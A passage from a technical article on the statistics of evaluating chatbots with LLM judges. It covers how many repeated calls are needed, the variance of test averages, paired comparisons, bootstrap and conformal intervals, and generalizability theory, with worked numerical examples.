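Yagubyan also had both judges pick the better of the two answers 50 times per task, with the order of the answers randomized. Yagubyan used the majority of the 50 votes as the reference verdict, then drew smaller random sets of votes to see how often fewer calls would give the same result.

| Tasks | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
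|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy tasks | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard tasks | 15 | more than 50 |

(On hard tasks, at least 10% of votes went against the majority.)

A single vote matched the reference 86.6% of the time. If every task had that probability, a majority of three votes would match 95% of the time. The average is 11 votes because agreement with the reference improves slowly on hard tasks. If a judge prefers one answer in 55% of its votes, a majority of 11 votes picks that answer only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes roughly 270 votes. When a judge is that evenly divided, reporting a near-tie is more useful than drawing enough votes to pick a winner.

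The figure of 11 may be too low for other uses. The smaller sets came from the same 50 votes as the reference, so the simulation leaves out the chance that another 50 votes would have a different majority. The tasks may also be harder than usual, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality.

### Averages over a test set

Evaluators often care more about a chatbot's average score over a whole test set than about its score on one item. The items are then a sample too, so another hundred questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different average, even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

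Let B² be the between-item variance, which is the variance of the judge's long-run average scores for different items. Let W² be the within-item variance, the average variance between calls about the same item. The mean of k scores for a randomly chosen item has variance B² + W²/k, because the choice of item and the noise in the calls are independent. Averaging over N independent items divides this by N:

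variance of the test average = (B² + W²/k) / N

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this standard result to tests of language models, treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. Repeated calls can reduce only the W²/k term, so they stop being useful once it is much smaller than B².

Suppose the between-item standard deviation is 2, the within-item standard deviation is 1, and the evaluator can afford 1,000 calls.

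| Design | Calls | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, once each | 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 100 items, ten times each | 1,000 | 0.202 | 0.40 |
| 122 items, once each | 122 | 0.202 | 0.40 |
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 0.224 | 0.44 |

For a fixed number of calls, the mean score across items is most precise when each item is scored once. With N items and k calls per item, the variance of the mean is (kB² + W²)/C, where C = Nk is the total number of calls, B is the standard deviation between items, and W is the standard deviation between repeated calls on the same item. If W is half of B, scoring 1,000 items once gives a margin of error about a third as wide as scoring 100 items ten times. Scoring just 122 items once is as precise as scoring 100 items ten times.

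The standard error for the 1,000 scores from 100 items is 0.202, calculated by averaging the scores for each item and dividing the standard deviation of those 100 averages by √100. The usual mistake is to treat all 1,000 scores as independent, which gives 0.071.

The same problem occurs when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

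Repeats are more useful when items are scored right or wrong. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance within questions (W²) is 1/6 and the variance between them (B²) is 1/12. Compared with one call per question, two calls cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds. Setting the temperature to 0 wouldn't help in this example. For true-or-false questions, the total variance with one call is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature 0 all of it lies between questions, where repeated calls can't reduce it.

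Miller's repeats are new answers from the model under test, whereas repeated judging reuses a saved answer. If G² is the variance between a chatbot's answers to the same question, and the judge scores each of g answers k times, the variance becomes

(B² + G²/g + W²/(gk)) / N

Here B² is the variance between questions. New answers reduce both of the last two terms, while repeated judging reduces only the last one.

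To use these formulas, the evaluator has to score at least some items more than once, because one call per item can't separate B² from W². The average of the per-item variances estimates W². The variance of the item means overestimates B², because the means still contain noise from the calls. Subtracting W²/k from that variance corrects for this.

### Expensive items and fixed sets

Repeats make more sense when items cost more than calls. Somebody may have to write each question, or pay an expert for a reference answer. If an item costs a and a call costs c, N items with k calls each cost N(a + ck). For a given budget, the variance is then proportional to

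(B² + W²/k)(a + ck) = B²a + W²c + B²ck + W²a/k

Only the last two terms depend on k, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = (W/B) × √(a/c)

Suppose an item costs $1, a call costs $0.01, and B and W are still 2 and 1. The best number of calls per item is 0.5 × √100, or 5. A budget of $105 then buys these designs:

| Calls per item | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.220 |
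| 5 | 100 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 95 | 0.208 |
| 50 | 70 | 0.240 |

Even when an item costs 100 times as much as a call, making five calls per item instead of one lowers the standard error by only 7%. Any number of calls per item from three to ten gives nearly the same precision, so the evaluator doesn't need exact values for B and W.

The answer changes if the claim is only about the items in the set. A teacher who wants the average grade of these 30 essays doesn't need to allow for other essays. The between-item variance drops out, and the variance of the average is W²/(Nk). In the earlier example, 100 items scored ten times each would have a standard error of 0.032. Because the items are fixed, only more calls can reduce this error.

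Sometimes the evaluator can afford to score only part of a fixed set. If it has M items and the evaluator scores a random N of them k times each, the variance is

(1 − N/M) × B²/N + W²/(Nk)

For a set of 1,000 items, it is again better to score more items than to repeat calls. Scoring all 1,000 once gives a standard error of 0.032, while scoring 100 of them ten times gives 0.19.

This holds for averages of scores, but not for every quantity an evaluator might estimate. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyzes one with an extra noise term that shrinks with the square of the number of repeats. For that quantity, the best design can use several calls per item even when items cost nothing extra.

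*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* argues that most tests are meant to measure a general ability, so their error bars should account for the choice of questions. One exception is a set of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

### Comparing two systems

When two chatbots answer the same questions, the evaluator should subtract their scores question by question and compute the standard error of the differences. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. The variance of the average difference is

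(ω² + W_A²/k + W_B²/k) / N

where ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the chatbots, and W_A² and W_B² are their within-item variances.

Suppose each chatbot has a between-item standard deviation of 2 and a within-item standard deviation of 1, and their long-run scores have a correlation of 0.8 across questions. Then ω² is 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.8), or 1.6. With 100 questions and one call per answer, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 0.19 if the evaluator uses it. Ten calls per answer lower the paired standard error to 0.13.

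Repeated calls help more with pairing because it removes much of the variance between items but none of the noise in the calls. Ten calls per item reduce the standard error by 29% here, compared with 9% in the single-chatbot example. New questions still help more than repeats when they are available, and 1,000 questions with one call per answer give a standard error of 0.06.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that this is common. Across many tests, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions once models were paired. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it gives the smallest accuracy difference that would count as significant:

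| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

All of the tests scored answers as right or wrong, so the balance may be different for ratings from an LLM judge.

A significant difference is not the same as a difference the test will reliably find. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test will miss it half of the time. To find a true difference of δ 80% of the time, Miller uses

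N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W_A²/k + W_B²/k) / δ²

In the chatbot example, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes 114 questions with one call per answer, or 63 questions with five calls per answer. The second design uses nearly three times as many calls in total.

In one example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation contains a small arithmetic error. It uses 1/9 as the variance of the differences between two sets of scores, but when each set has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, that variance is 1/12. The corrected number is 727 questions.

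Published comparisons often don't allow for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reanalyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Resampling by item

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula for the standard error. The evaluator draws N items at random from the test set, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. All k scores for each drawn item are included, and the evaluator computes their average. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95% interval. For a paired comparison, both systems' scores are included for each drawn item.

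In a post on its engineering blog, the job site Indeed tested this and some alternatives in a simulation with 200 inputs, five calls per input and a true accuracy of 70%. A good 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of trials and be as narrow as possible.

| What each bootstrap draw uses | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| All five calls of each chosen input | 95.2% | 0.059 |
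| Five calls redrawn within each chosen input | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| One random call of each chosen input | 100% | 0.127 |
| The most frequent answer of each chosen input | 0% | 0.089 |

Redrawing the calls counts their noise twice, and using one call loses the benefit of averaging, so both methods give intervals that are too wide. Taking the most frequent answer fails because the intervals then describe the accuracy of a vote, which is higher than that of a single call.

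The interval may be too narrow on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model gets all 30 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero, even though its true accuracy may be below 100%. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample is 30 out of 30.

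### Stable totals and unstable items

In a rerun of an existing benchmark, *MÖVE* scored 200 instances ten times each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge at temperature 0. Scores still varied between calls, with an average spread per instance of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. Changing the judge model made a larger difference. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

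These widths are close to what one call per instance would give. With a spread of 0.05, the mean of 200 single scores has an interval about 0.014 wide, and averaging ten calls per instance would narrow it to about 0.004. *MÖVE* notes that the reported widths are similar to the gaps between neighboring models in its ranking, and recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

Individual results can change much more than the total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared two models on 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, using the same answers, instructions and judge version (GPT-4.1 at temperature 0). The totals were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) from one run to another.

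The total barely moved because the changes mostly canceled. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favor of the first model and 49 in favor of the second. If every change were equally likely to go either way, a difference of about ten between those counts would be typical. A prompt's outcome changed 43.4% of the time when an earlier run had judged it an exact tie, compared with about 5% when there was a clear winner.

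One run may therefore be enough to say that the two models are about equally good, but not to use the 500 verdicts as training labels or to find the prompts on which a new model got worse. Even the total can be too noisy to rank models on a crowded leaderboard. In Yorke's three runs, the same model came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

### Why recommendations range from one call to fifty

Much of the disagreement over how many samples to draw comes from different goals. The board study used 50 runs to get a stable mean for each image, but its main results compared whole courses, which averaged 47 images each. If every image had a spread of 0.34, one call per image would leave an error of about 0.05 in a course average from call-to-call variation, about the same as the error for one image after 50 runs.

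When estimating an average, the number of calls to make per item depends on the share of the variance that lies between items, ρ = B²/(B² + W²). Making k calls per item instead of one multiplies the standard error of the average by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), which never falls below √ρ.

| Example | ρ | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed's simulation | 0.025 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
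| Yagubyan's ratings | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviations of 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The Indeed blog recommends three or five calls per input, or a pilot if the extra cost matters. In its simulation, five calls more than halve the error, but the simulation uses a value of ρ that the blog describes as extremely small. Its estimates of ρ from a real test, MMLU-Pro, ranged from about 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, five calls would lower the error by only 4%.

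Yagubyan recommends at least 10 calls in general, 20 for publications and 50 for decisions such as releasing a model. These numbers are for verdicts on single comparisons, where close cases need many votes. One or two calls may be enough for essay scores that barely change when the judge scores the same essay again.

Readers of most papers cannot tell whether the number of calls was sufficient. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined 227 papers that compared systems using an LLM judge, and only about 20% stated whether the evaluation had been repeated.

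For a new judge and task, a pilot of five calls on each of 30 items is a reasonable start. These 150 calls give a good estimate of the within-item variance, a rough estimate of the between-item variance and a preliminary estimate of the validity rate. If every repeated score is identical, the evaluator should check for cached replies before settling on one call per item. In Anand's first attempt at repeated scoring, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

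## What the spread measures

Papers often call the spread, such as the 1.27 for the ice answer, the "uncertainty" of a score. But they also use that word for the standard error, for the judge's error against a reference, and for disagreement among people.

### Four quantities called "uncertainty"

Suppose a panel of physicists also rates the ice answer. Their ratings average 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the judge's long-run average is 6.9 and its true spread is 1.27.

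| Quantity | 1 call | 9 calls | 100 calls | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of single scores | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Standard error of the judge's mean | 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Expected error against the physicists' average | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement among the physicists | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The third row follows from a formula in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which splits a judge's error on an item into two parts. The systematic part, b, is the judge's long-run average minus the reference. The random part changes from call to call. Averaging n independent calls leaves b unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n, so the expected (root mean square) error is

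√(b² + σ²/n)

where σ is the spread. Here b is 1.0. Nine calls lower the error from 1.62 to 1.09, the next 91 lower it by another 0.08, and no number of calls can bring it below 1.0. The evaluator can't calculate b from the judge's scores alone, because it depends on the physicists' ratings.

More calls to the judge don't affect the physicists' disagreement either. One physicist may take off three points because the answer leaves out hydrogen bonds, while another thinks a beginner doesn't need them. Asking more physicists would make their average more precise but wouldn't make them agree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) points out that people are also inconsistent with themselves. With only one rating from each physicist, we can't separate this inconsistency from real differences of opinion.

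The four quantities can differ greatly. The two small judges in Tiwari's study nearly always repeated their scores, but those scores differed from the average human rating by 27.7 points (Llama-3-8B) and 18.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama's scores were 23.0 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high. The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them explains little of the error.

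An evaluator can also change the spread without changing the systematic error. Sunkavalli compared essay scores from eleven judges at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Depending on the judge, 38–100% of the variance between repeated calls at 0.7 came from the temperature. But no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

### How the scale limits the spread

On a scale from a to b, the largest possible spread depends on the mean, m. Every score x lies between a and b, so the product (x − a)(b − x) is never negative. Its average over all the scores is (m − a)(b − m) minus the variance, and this can't be negative either. The spread is therefore at most

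√((m − a)(b − m))

Only a judge that always gives the lowest or the highest score on the scale reaches this limit.

Whole-number scores also set a minimum spread. A judge can't average 9.5 by giving the same whole number every time. The spread is smallest when the judge uses only the two whole numbers on either side of the mean, and it then equals √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fractional part of the mean.

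| Mean on a 1–10 scale | Smallest spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 7.0 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 7.2 | 0.40 | 4.17 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 9.5 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 9.9 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

(These limits apply to a standard deviation that divides by n. Dividing by n − 1 raises both by about 5% for ten scores.)

The spread may be small near the top of the scale because scores can't go above the maximum. In Ayyagari's tests, MT-Bench scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 9.58 and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.64. An answer with a mean of 9.58 can have a spread of at most 1.90, compared with 3.96 for one with a mean of 7.64. It is fairer to compare judges' spreads on items where their mean scores are similar.

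The minimum spread matters when a judge is very consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the lecture board 5,000 times for readability and gave only eights and nines. The spread of 0.34 is the minimum for the mean of 8.86. Because the judge used only those two scores, the mean determines the spread.

### Two groups of scores

Suppose ten calls return five 5s and five 9s. The mean is 7, which none of the calls returned. Ten calls about a different answer return 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 10 and 10. Both sets have a mean of 7, a spread of 2.11 and a standard error of 0.67, but 7 is a typical score only in the second.

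With the first set, the evaluator should read some replies from each group. The judge may be interpreting a criterion in two ways, as with the chatbot that explained why it couldn't supply a diagram. If so, a clearer prompt might leave only one group. Or the judge may identify a real mistake in only half of its replies, in which case the 5s are more informative than the 9s.

The counts of each score for one item on a ten-point scale fit on one line, so a report on a few items can always include them. In a larger study, they are most useful for items with few scores near the mean and for decisions that depend on a cutoff. If the pass mark is 6, the answer with five 5s and five 9s passes with a mean of 7, but half of its scores are below the pass mark.

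Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how often a judge's score distribution has more than one peak. They calculated the smallest amount of probability that must be added to make the distribution rise to a single peak and then fall, and divided that amount by the new total. For the five 5s and five 9s, this means adding 0.5 at each of 6, 7 and 8, so the result is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6.

For pointwise scores from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the average was at most 0.04 on a 9-point scale but 0.36 to 0.44 on a 99-point scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute most of the difference to round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 3.6% each, and the numbers next to them only 0.2% each. Peaks at 70, 75 and 80 on a long scale are therefore weak evidence of conflicting judgments. Grouping the scores into bands of ten removes most of these artificial peaks.

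Two real groups may still be more common than the 9-point figures suggest, because these probabilities leave out the variation between explanations.

### What identical scores allow

Five identical scores have a spread and a standard error of zero, but the judge may still give other scores fairly often. If it gives a different score with probability p, five independent calls all miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n identical scores, it is

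p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical scores in a row | Another score could occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of calls |
| 5 | 45% of calls |
| 10 | 26% of calls |
| 20 | 14% of calls |
| 59 | 5% of calls |
| 299 | 1% of calls |

If a judge returns 7 on all five calls, its long-run mean could still be well below 7. At 95% confidence, other scores could occur in up to 45% of calls. If 3 occurs that often and the rest are 7s, the mean is 5.2. "Five calls, all 7" is therefore a better description than "7 ± 0". Copies of one cached reply count as a single call, which raises the upper bound from 45% to 95%.

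Identical scores on many items are better evidence of the judge's typical behavior than identical scores on one item. Llama-3-8B gave the same score three times for 97.3% of Tiwari's 300 answers. If every answer had the same chance of getting a score other than its usual one, that chance would be about 0.9% per call. But the chance could be much higher for a few answers, and three matching scores can't rule that out for any single answer.

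### Does a larger spread mean a larger error?

Spread should be somewhat related to error, because a vague or borderline answer can make the judge's scores both less accurate and less consistent between calls. But a judge that misinterprets an answer the same way every time will have a small spread and a large error.

The strongest positive result here is in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Three LLM judges classified 50 texts about political institutions by which country each text favored. Messing ran each judge with five prompts at three temperatures, for 45 configurations in total, and compared the results with the majority vote of nine people. The judges tended to be less accurate on texts with more variance across configurations, with a correlation of −0.68 (95% interval −0.80 to −0.51).

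Most of this variation could come from differences between judges or prompts rather than from repeated calls, and ten calls to one judge with one prompt would never reveal those differences. The outputs were also classifications, not numeric scores. With a two-way label, the accuracy on a text determines its variance. If a share q of configurations classifies the text correctly, the variance is q(1 − q), which is zero at 100% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%. The variance is also zero when every configuration is wrong, so the strong correlation suggests that such texts were uncommon in this set.

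Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether a judge's spread correlates with disagreement among people. They used 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. The table gives the rank correlation between the standard deviation of the human ratings and that of the judge's score distribution.

| Attribute | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
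| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

On MT-Bench, the correlations for pointwise scores were weak, between 0.14 and 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. The researchers calculated the judges' spread from token probabilities, so repeated calls could give different results. A spread that predicts disagreement among people also may not predict the judge's error, because people can disagree about an answer even when the judge's mean matches their average exactly.

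A filter based on spread can accept wrong scores. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three generations of AI scoring on the same handwritten thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. In the 2024 version, software transcribed each student's work and GPT-4 scored it ten times. The system accepted the 212 of 252 exams whose standard deviations added up to less than 10 points and whose total score was above one point. But if the transcription contained an error, the ten scores could agree closely and still be wrong.

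The 2025 version compared the AI's average judgments with a statistical model of each student's ability and each step's difficulty. If a strong student received no credit for an easy step, the result would stand out even if all ten runs agreed. The 2026 version has GPT-6 Astra score each exam only once and recommend cases for human review.

Repeated calls may not be the best way to measure a judge's confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared agreement among repeated samples with the confidence the model reported when asked. Agreement cost more and was a worse guide to whether a grade was correct. In Lail's tests, however, a judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its error, so an evaluator should check either measure against some human scores before relying on it.

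### Choosing items for expert labels

If experts can label only some of the items, it makes sense to send them those where their labels will help most. Lail separates two sources of uncertainty about what an expert would say. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among the experts, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the judge's limited information about their views. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

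Lail first tested a judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. The judge read a description of each die and predicted how often each face would come up. Lail measured the spread of the predictions across three wordings of the prompt, and measured error as the total difference between the predicted and true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Information in the description | Error | Spread across wordings | Stated confidence (0–100) |
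|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.0002 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0008 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.41 | 0.0018 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 14.8 |

The spread was smallest when the judge had no information about the die. It predicted equal chances for all three faces every time, which is wrong for a biased die.

Lail's method estimates what the judge doesn't know by treating the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of expert labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts will choose A, 30% B and 10% C, and the prediction is worth five labels. It counts as 3 labels for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. If five real experts choose B four times and C once, the totals become 3, 5.5 and 1.5, so the new estimate is 30%, 55% and 15%. An item with many labels split evenly between A and B is still uncertain, but one more label would barely change the estimate.

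Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people each had labeled according to whether the first sentence implies the second. Each rule picked 311 pairs for extra labels:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than a random choice. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well. Lail explains that the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail had planned a closely related ranking as the main test, but it had no clear advantage over total uncertainty.

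Lail divides the variance of the next expert's numeric rating into three parts: the expert's own inconsistency, disagreement among experts, and uncertainty about their average. Only the third shrinks as experts add ratings. The judge's spread over repeated calls is not one of these parts. Both experiments used categories, so they don't test the numeric version.

### Why the judge's scores are not enough

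To measure error, the evaluator needs reference scores for at least some items, or strong assumptions about the judge. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved that on a scale with three or more levels, even unlimited scores from a judge may not reveal which of two systems is truly better. Suppose a judge scores two chatbots from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | True mean if the judge is accurate | True mean if half of the true 2s get a 1 |
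|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Chatbot B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Chatbot B is better if the judge is accurate, and chatbot A is better if the judge is harsh on answers that deserve a 2. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so the ranking would be unknown even if the standard errors were zero. With only two score levels, such as right and wrong, the ranking can be recovered if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system and gives the low score more often to bad answers than to good ones.

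### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses reference scores to put an interval around a judge's score. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied it to ratings. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect human reference scores for n items, called the calibration set.
2. Have the judge score the same items, and calculate the absolute difference between the two scores for each.
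3. Sort the differences from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new item, report the judge's score plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration items, q is the 90th smallest difference. If q is 2, the interval for the ice answer, whose mean is 6.89, runs from 4.89 to 8.89. A 90% interval requires at least nine calibration items, and a 95% interval requires at least 19. With fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the interval has to cover the whole scale.

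The method works because the new item's difference is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 differences. This requires the new item and the calibration items to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A random sample of the same kind of item meets this condition. Essays from last year's students may not, if this year's question is different. For a target of 1 − α, the chance that the interval contains the reference score is then

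1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that no two differences be equal. The lower limit holds even if the judge is bad, because its intervals are then wide.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate methods, which use the probabilities of the score tokens from a single reply. For 1,600 news summaries, the reference was the average of three human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and half of the summaries formed the calibration set. These are the results for GPT-4o mini with R2CCP, the method that the researchers thought best balanced coverage and width:

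| Criterion | Average width | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% |

The scale is four points long, so the coherence interval covers about two-thirds of it. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found an average interval width of 3.05 at 90% coverage for a model judging answers about images.

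Coverage was much less reliable on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 items each. With GPT-4o mini, average coverage over 30 random splits ranged from 69% to 99%, depending on the method and the dataset. The low figures suggest that some of the methods, as applied here, didn't meet the conditions of the guarantee, which holds on average for a calibration set of any size. Sheng and colleagues instead attribute the low coverage to the small calibration sets. Widening the intervals to the nearest possible ratings raised coverage.

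*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used the simple version on 240 summaries from the same collection. Coverage met the 90% target for all four judges on all four criteria, but many of the intervals were so wide that they were almost useless. For fluency, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained an average of 4.99 of the five possible scores.

The two studies got such different results for fluency because they placed the intervals differently. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores were about two points away from the human ratings on average, so an interval centered on one of its scores has to be very wide to include the human rating. R2CCP can learn from the calibration set where the human ratings usually lie, and move the interval there. Using the midpoint of its interval as the score reduced the mean squared error for fluency from 3.91 to 0.44.

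Coverage of 90% is an average across all items. If 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard, coverage could be 97% on the easy items and 62% on the hard ones. Gupta and Kumar suggest using interval width to find hard items, because it correlated with the judges' errors at 0.576. But that figure combines all four criteria, and within each criterion the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.34.

In their version, q is the same for every item that a judge scores on one criterion, so the width varies mainly because the scale cuts some intervals short. If q is 2, a score of 3 gives an interval from 1 to 5, while a score of 5 gives a narrower one, from 3 to 5, only because the scale ends at 5.

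With repeated calls, the evaluator can give each item its own interval width by dividing each difference in step 2 by the item's spread plus a small constant, such as 0.5, to avoid dividing by zero. If q is then 1.5, the ice answer gets an interval of 6.89 ± 1.5 × (1.27 + 0.5), or 4.2 to 9.5, while an answer with a spread of 0.3 gets ± 1.2. The calibration items need the same number of calls, prompt and settings as the new ones. The coverage guarantee holds even if the spread doesn't predict error, but the narrow intervals would then miss more often than the wide ones.

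## Errors that more samples do not remove

As the previous section explained, more calls reduce the random part of a judge's error but not the systematic part, or bias:

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the bias, σ is the spread and n is the number of valid scores. If the judge's average for the ice answer were 1.5 points too high, with the same spread of 1.27, a single call would have a typical error of about 1.96 points. Ten calls would lower the error to 1.55, and no number of calls would bring it below 1.5. Random variation would make up 42% of the squared error with one call and 7% with ten.

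A bias of 1.5 points can have several causes. The judge may score every answer too high, the wording of the prompt may raise scores, or this judge may overrate this particular answer. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator has to try other prompts and other judges.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much each of these choices changes the scores. In the simplest design, every judge scores every item with every prompt wording, several times each. The model treats each score as a sum:

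score = overall mean + item + prompt + judge + item×prompt + item×judge + prompt×judge + item×prompt×judge + run

The judge effect is severity, which moves all of a judge's scores up or down together. The item×judge effect is a judge's bias for or against a particular item. If one judge gives two answers 7 and 5 and another gives them 6 and 4, the judges differ only in severity. If the second judge gives 4 and 6 instead, the judges rank the answers in opposite orders.

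Each effect has a variance component, written V below, and statistical software can estimate all of them from the full set of scores. The evaluator then uses the components to predict the error of other designs. For an average over q prompts, m judges and r runs of each combination, the error that affects rankings is

ranking error = V(item×prompt)/q + V(item×judge)/m + V(item×prompt×judge)/(qm) + V(run)/(qmr)

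More runs shrink only the last term. More judges shrink every term except the first, and more prompts shrink every term except the second. Severity doesn't appear, because it moves all the items equally and leaves their order alone. It does matter when the level of the score matters, for example with a pass mark:

absolute error = ranking error + V(prompt)/q + V(judge)/m + V(prompt×judge)/(qm)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

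generalizability coefficient = V(item) / [V(item) + ranking error]

dependability coefficient = V(item) / [V(item) + absolute error]

### A worked example with simulated data

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method using simulated data, so the numbers don't describe any real model. In the example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time on an assignment. Three judges score each request from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, with four wordings of the prompt and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 scores.

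| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Items (the learners' requests) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Item × judge | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Judge severity | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item × prompt × judge | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Prompt severity | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Item × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Prompt × judge | 0.009 | 0.5% |

With one call per item, the ranking error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108, or 0.386. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 1.089 ÷ 1.475, or 0.74.

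| Prompts × judges × runs | Calls per item | Coefficient for ranking | Coefficient for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
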